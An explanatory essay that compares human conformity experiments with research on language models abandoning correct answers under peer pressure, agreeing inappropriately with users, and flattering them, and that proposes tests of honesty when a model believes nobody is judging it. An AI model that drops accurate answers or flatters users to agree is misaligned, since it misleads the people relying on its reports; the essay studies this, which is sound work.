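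Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), distinguish two reasons a person might conform. Normative influence leads someone to conform with another person's positive expectations, for instance to avoid ridicule. Informational influence leads someone to accept what another person says as evidence about reality. Two participants may therefore give the same wrong answer for different reasons, one because he fears that the others will laugh and the other because he suspects a trick of the light.

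To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard ran variations of Asch's experiment with 101 students. Each student made 36 judgements. In 24 of these, three other people appeared to agree on a wrong answer. In the anonymous versions, the students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button.

| Situation | Average errors matching the others' wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
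| Anonymous, as a group competing for a prize | 12.47 |
| Face to face, after writing down and signing their own answer | 2.52 |
| Anonymous, after writing their own answer on a pad and then erasing it | 3.90 |

Anonymity reduced the errors by only about a sixth. The students still made far more errors than the people in Asch's control group, who judged the lines alone and averaged well under one error each. Informational influence may therefore explain a good part of an effect that people usually attribute to social pressure. Deutsch and Gerard thought anonymity would have made a larger difference if they had explained it better, because many students did not realise the others could not identify their answers.

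Writing down an answer first had a larger effect. Deutsch and Gerard attribute this to normative influence in the opposite direction, since people also expect themselves and each other to stand by their own judgement. They conclude that groups can use normative influence to support independent thinking as well as suppress it. Raters who reward an assistant for correcting them would be doing something similar.

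### Language models in Asch's position

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, put 11 language models in a similar position. Each model answered 3,299 multiple-choice questions testing reasoning and language, first alone and then after reading six other agents' answers. The researchers measured how often a model that had been right alone was wrong the second time. For the largest model from each of five families, this happened in an average of 23.5 per cent of cases when the six others gave a wrong answer. The average rose to 31.3 per cent when the others had been right in earlier rounds.

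The average was highest, at 47.2 per cent, when the others had been wrong in earlier rounds and were now right. This is odd if the models were trying to fit in, because they gave up a correct answer that the whole group shared. Weng and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from the earlier errors to doubt their peers. The models may also have continued the run of wrong answers they had just read, and neither explanation involves a wish for acceptance.

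The students in Deutsch and Gerard's face-to-face experiment went along with the wrong answer about 30 per cent of the time, which is similar to some of these rates, but their task was much easier. They were matching lines, whereas the models' questions were hard enough to justify giving weight to other answers when a model was uncertain.

Experiments of this kind also change two things at once, because the model reads a wrong answer and learns that somebody gave it. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by removing the speaker. Six small open models answered a question, read six lines supporting a wrong answer, and answered again. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that they abandoned.

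| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer suggested | 10.3% |
| The wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer, attributed to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer, attributed to a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| The wrong answer, in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |
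| The wrong answer, in a corrupted log | 67.7% |

Most of the effect occurred without anyone whose approval the model could win or lose. Adding a plain label for each person made the models somewhat less likely to give way, and a reference text moved them about as much as a panel of professors. A model might take an unattributed line to be the user's own opinion, but that doesn't explain the result with the corrupted log well. Deutsch and Gerard considered a similar case, in which someone changes a judgement after a measuring instrument gives a different reading. They thought this was hardly normative influence, except in the most indirect sense.

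Hu and Qu's models also had access to their own first answer when they answered again. Writing down an answer helped the students resist the group, but the models still abandoned most of their correct answers. The comparison is loose because Hu and Qu did not repeat the test without the first answer, so having it may have helped the models a little. The models were also much smaller than those behind commercial assistants, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

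Larger models also conform, but they seem to be more selective. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model fill in the blank in each of ten sentences 100 times to find out which words it preferred. One sentence was about a surgeon who "remained" something despite the chaos in the emergency room. The researchers then gave each model a choice between words, with and without a report that other participants had all chosen the one it preferred less.

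When ten others chose a word that the model sometimes produced on its own, the model chose that word 49 percentage points more often. The increase was 30 points for a word it had never produced but that was close in meaning to its favourite, 24 points for one that shared only some of the meaning, and zero for words with a clearly different meaning. A model that preferred "calm" for the surgeon would often switch to "composed", but almost never to "awake".

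Asch's participants accepted answers that were plainly wrong, and the recent models hardly ever did anything comparable. Their behaviour looks more like that of a person who lets other people's choices decide between two good synonyms. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou say that social pressure has no meaningful counterpart in language models. Their experiment could not have found much of it anyway, because nothing in the prompts made the other participants' opinions matter.

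### Votes on record and descriptions of the user

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a question with no right answer. Each model played a member of a 20-person meeting that had to decide whether to display an apple or a banana. The prompt told the model that it privately preferred one fruit and that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other.

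Four of the six models sided with their colleagues more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. With a public ballot, five models conformed more when the vote would count in their performance review than when it would not. One of them was GPT-5.1, whose votes had hardly changed when the ballot was made public without that consequence.

This result is the best evidence here for something like normative influence, because making a vote public gives no information about which fruit is better. The prompt did not say that the review would reward agreement, so the models must have drawn on what they had learned about workplaces. But a model that has learned from many stories about office life may instead be predicting that an employee in this scene would go along with the group, and writing the vote accordingly. No review was going to happen, and the researchers had assigned the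 model the preference it gave up.

The experiment is also narrower than its 120 repetitions of each condition suggest. Five of the six models ran at settings that make them give almost the same reply every time, so the results depend largely on a handful of prompts. Giving way over a fruit bowl also does not require dishonesty, so the experiment does not test the conflict between approval and honesty that matters for assistants.

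Bito et al. also compared activations inside Llama 3.1 70B. The sentence that made the vote public and the one saying that the colleagues had studied the room shifted activations in the model's earlier layers in different directions. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of conformity may work differently inside the model. But the two sentences are about different things, so the activations would probably differ somewhat even if the model conformed in the same way each time.

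Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested user profiles, which are closer to how people use assistants. A profile placed directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. When a long conversation came between the two, the increase was 3.87 points if the conversation was about mathematics, science and programming, and 1.82 points if it was the user's own earlier conversation.

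Long personal conversations increased inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even without a profile and even when the conversations came from a different person. A long technical conversation lowered it by 1.45 points. The models therefore seem to have responded partly to the personal tone of the conversations, not only to information about the user they were answering.

After the user's own earlier conversation, inappropriate agreement stayed at about 34 per cent with the least open users and rose from 14 to 16.8 per cent with the most open. If the models had been anticipating disapproval, one might expect that conversation to matter most for users who dislike being contradicted. The changes are small, so this is only weak evidence against anticipation.

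Making a vote public or describing the user can change a model's reply, even though nobody will reward or punish the model for it. These details trigger tendencies the model already has. For a person, they often carry an incentive as well. An employee who learns that the manager no longer reads the votes may start to vote freely, but a model that tends to agree would keep doing so until someone retrained it or changed its instructions.

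### What people have to lose

Deutsch and Gerard offered a pair of theatre tickets to each member of the five most accurate groups out of 20, so the students had a reason to answer correctly. They still made more than twice as many errors as the anonymous students who were not in a group. Seven of the 15 said without being asked that they had felt an obligation to the other members, and nobody outside the groups said this. Loyalty to a group that existed only for the experiment apparently mattered more to some of them than winning.

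Social sanctions work by threatening what people already want or need, such as acceptance by a group or income from an employer. A poor rating does not threaten anything similar for an assistant, and researchers disagree about whether training makes models want high scores at all.

A person can resist social pressure in a way that an assistant cannot resist a low rating in training. Someone who tells a friend an unwelcome truth may lose the friendship and still be just as honest the next year. Social sanctions usually change the consequences of acting on a value, and any change in the value itself tends to come later. In preference training, the rating's only effect is to change the assistant's disposition, making that kind of reply less likely.

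A person in a value conflict loses something they care about whichever way they choose, but nothing in the ratings themselves gives an assistant a similar loss. Its behaviour can still show a conflict, because two dispositions can pull it towards different replies even if it has no needs and loses nothing.

Social pressure has another effect on people that may have a counterpart in assistants. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared people's values with how often they behaved in ways that express them. The strength of the link varied widely:

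| Link between value and behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that norms partly hide the effect of values on behaviour. In an office where everyone is expected to help a new colleague, people who care little about helping will do it too, so seeing someone help reveals little about their values. But nobody expects office workers to go skydiving, so those who do probably value excitement.

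Benevolence, which includes helpfulness and honesty, is among the values that least predict people's behaviour. If the same is true of assistants, an assistant's polite and helpful replies are poor evidence of what it would do without pressure, because training rewards such replies in every assistant.

The link between values and behaviour also depends on the person. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues) proposes that a value is more closely related to behaviour in people who consider it more important. *The Moderating Effect of Conformism Values* (Lönnqvist, Walkowitz and colleagues, 2009) found in three studies that how much people value conformity helps determine whether they act on social norms or on their other values. Models differ widely in how strongly they react to a user profile, which might be a rough parallel, with some assistants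 much more conformist than others.

Researchers could look for the counterpart directly by measuring how reliably several assistants correct a false claim in a document, first when the user has expressed no opinion and then when the user insists that the claim is true. The hypothetical figures below show two possible results for a pair of assistants.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
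| Corrects the claim when the user has no opinion | 98% | 80% |
| Corrects it under pressure, if pressure hides the difference | 40% | 38% |
| Corrects it under pressure, if pressure reveals the difference | 95% | 20% |

The second row would resemble what Bardi and Schwartz describe, because the assistants' behaviour under pressure would no longer depend much on how honest they are without it. The third row would mean that pressure affects some assistants much more than others, as it might with people who differ in how much they care about conformity.

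Even a clear result for assistants would be hard to interpret in the same way as the human one. Psychologists can measure a person's values with a questionnaire separate from the behaviour they want to explain, although people may also answer it to look good. An assistant's questionnaire answers and its behaviour, with or without pressure, have all been shaped by the same training. Researchers would also have to compare many models, since all copies of one model have the same parameters and would count as a single person.

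### Learning honesty through approval

The friend who lies to please the bakery owners probably learned to value honesty long before meeting them. An assistant, by contrast, may have learned both honesty and pleasing from the same set of comparisons, because raters chose the accurate reply for one request and the flattering reply for another. The conflict could then simply be the result of inconsistency in those comparisons.

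But children also learn honesty partly through approval. Parents praise a child for admitting to breaking a window, and later praise the same child for pretending to like a gift. Few people would conclude that the child's later honesty is only a way of pleasing its parents. Deutsch and Gerard similarly suggest that people come to expect self-reliance of themselves partly because it once won their parents' approval, and that they later feel guilt or anxiety when they fall short.

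In 1958 the psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three processes of attitude change: compliance, identification and internalisation. In identification, people adopt a view because it goes with a relationship or role they value. Simply Psychology summarises compliance as agreeing in public but not in private, because of reward or punishment, and internalisation as agreeing in private too. It describes compliance as short-lived and internalisation as lasting. A child who owns up only when a parent is watching is complying, while one who also owns up when nobody could find out has internalised honesty.

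A value learned through approval can stop depending on it. Two tendencies from the same training can therefore really conflict. A child who has internalised both honesty and kindness, for example, can be torn between them when an aunt asks whether a jumper was a good choice, even though the same parents taught both.

Kelman's distinction between compliance and internalisation is hard to apply to assistants. Compliance should end when the reward ends, but assistants keep flattering users months after training, when no rating will follow. By that test, an assistant may have internalised flattery as thoroughly as honesty. A better test is whether the assistant becomes more or less honest when the prompt suggests that nobody is judging it, or that the judge prefers a falsehood. The fruit experiment tested conformity in this way by comparing public and secret ballots, and a version with factual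 questions could test honesty. However, a prompt that promises secrecy may itself look like a test to the model, which would complicate the result.

When people internalise a value, they also do more than keep acting on it. They may find reasons for honesty as they grow up, for instance after a friend deceives them, and can then defend it even against the parents who first taught it. Most evidence about assistants measures how often they give a certain reply, which cannot show whether anything similar has happened.

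The two tendencies in an assistant may also share less of their origin than the objection assumes. A language model learns a lot about what is true from the text it is trained to predict, before any rater sees its replies. Raters can reward the model for using this knowledge, but they do not have to supply it. When an assistant knows that a user is wrong and agrees anyway, at least one side of the conflict existed before preference training.

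### Agreeable habits in human text

The tendency to please may exist before preference training. Human writing is full of polite agreement, and people online often choose to talk with others who share their views. A model trained to predict such conversations may learn that a reply usually agrees with the message before it, even if no rater rewards agreement.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave models a short description of a user and then a multiple-choice question on politics, philosophy or AI research. Larger models more often chose the answer the described user would favour. Models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) did this about as much as models that had. RLHF therefore did not seem to have created the tendency, but it did not remove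 it either.

In 2023 a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist put the same questions to OpenAI's models and got a different result, published on LessWrong as *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*. The models trained only to predict text showed little or no tendency to match the user's view, and the tendency did not increase with model size. Some of the versions tuned to follow instructions did match the user's view. Models are therefore not always sycophantic before preference training. Whether they are may depend on the text they learned from or on how the test presents the conversation.

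Between these two stages, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers, which could also teach it to agree. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning, but this does not show whether the original text or the later examples were responsible. The conformity experiments have the same limitation. Hu and Qu's six models had all been tuned to follow instructions, so their tendency to accept a repeated answer could come from any stage of their training. A model tuned to follow the instructions in its prompt might well give extra weight to the claims there too.

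Human text and approval can both contribute to a model's agreement with false claims. According to Shapira and colleagues, a reward that favours agreement has little to reinforce if the model almost never agrees with false claims to begin with. The model could learn to agree from human text, and raters could then make agreeable replies more common. Approval would still be a cause in that case, but it would be strengthening a habit the model had learned from the text.

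If much of the habit does come from text, social pressure may have influenced assistants in a way the comparison leaves out. People soften criticism and go along with their friends partly because they fear what others will think, and this affects what they write. A model that learns from their writing could copy the effects of sanctions on other people without facing any itself. A child can similarly copy a parent's habit of never disagreeing with guests without knowing what the parent was afraid of.

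Researchers could estimate how much each source contributes by measuring one model's agreement with false claims after each stage of training, using the same questions and format. They could also train a copy through the later stages with raters who do not reward such agreement. The difference between the two models would show how much approval had added.
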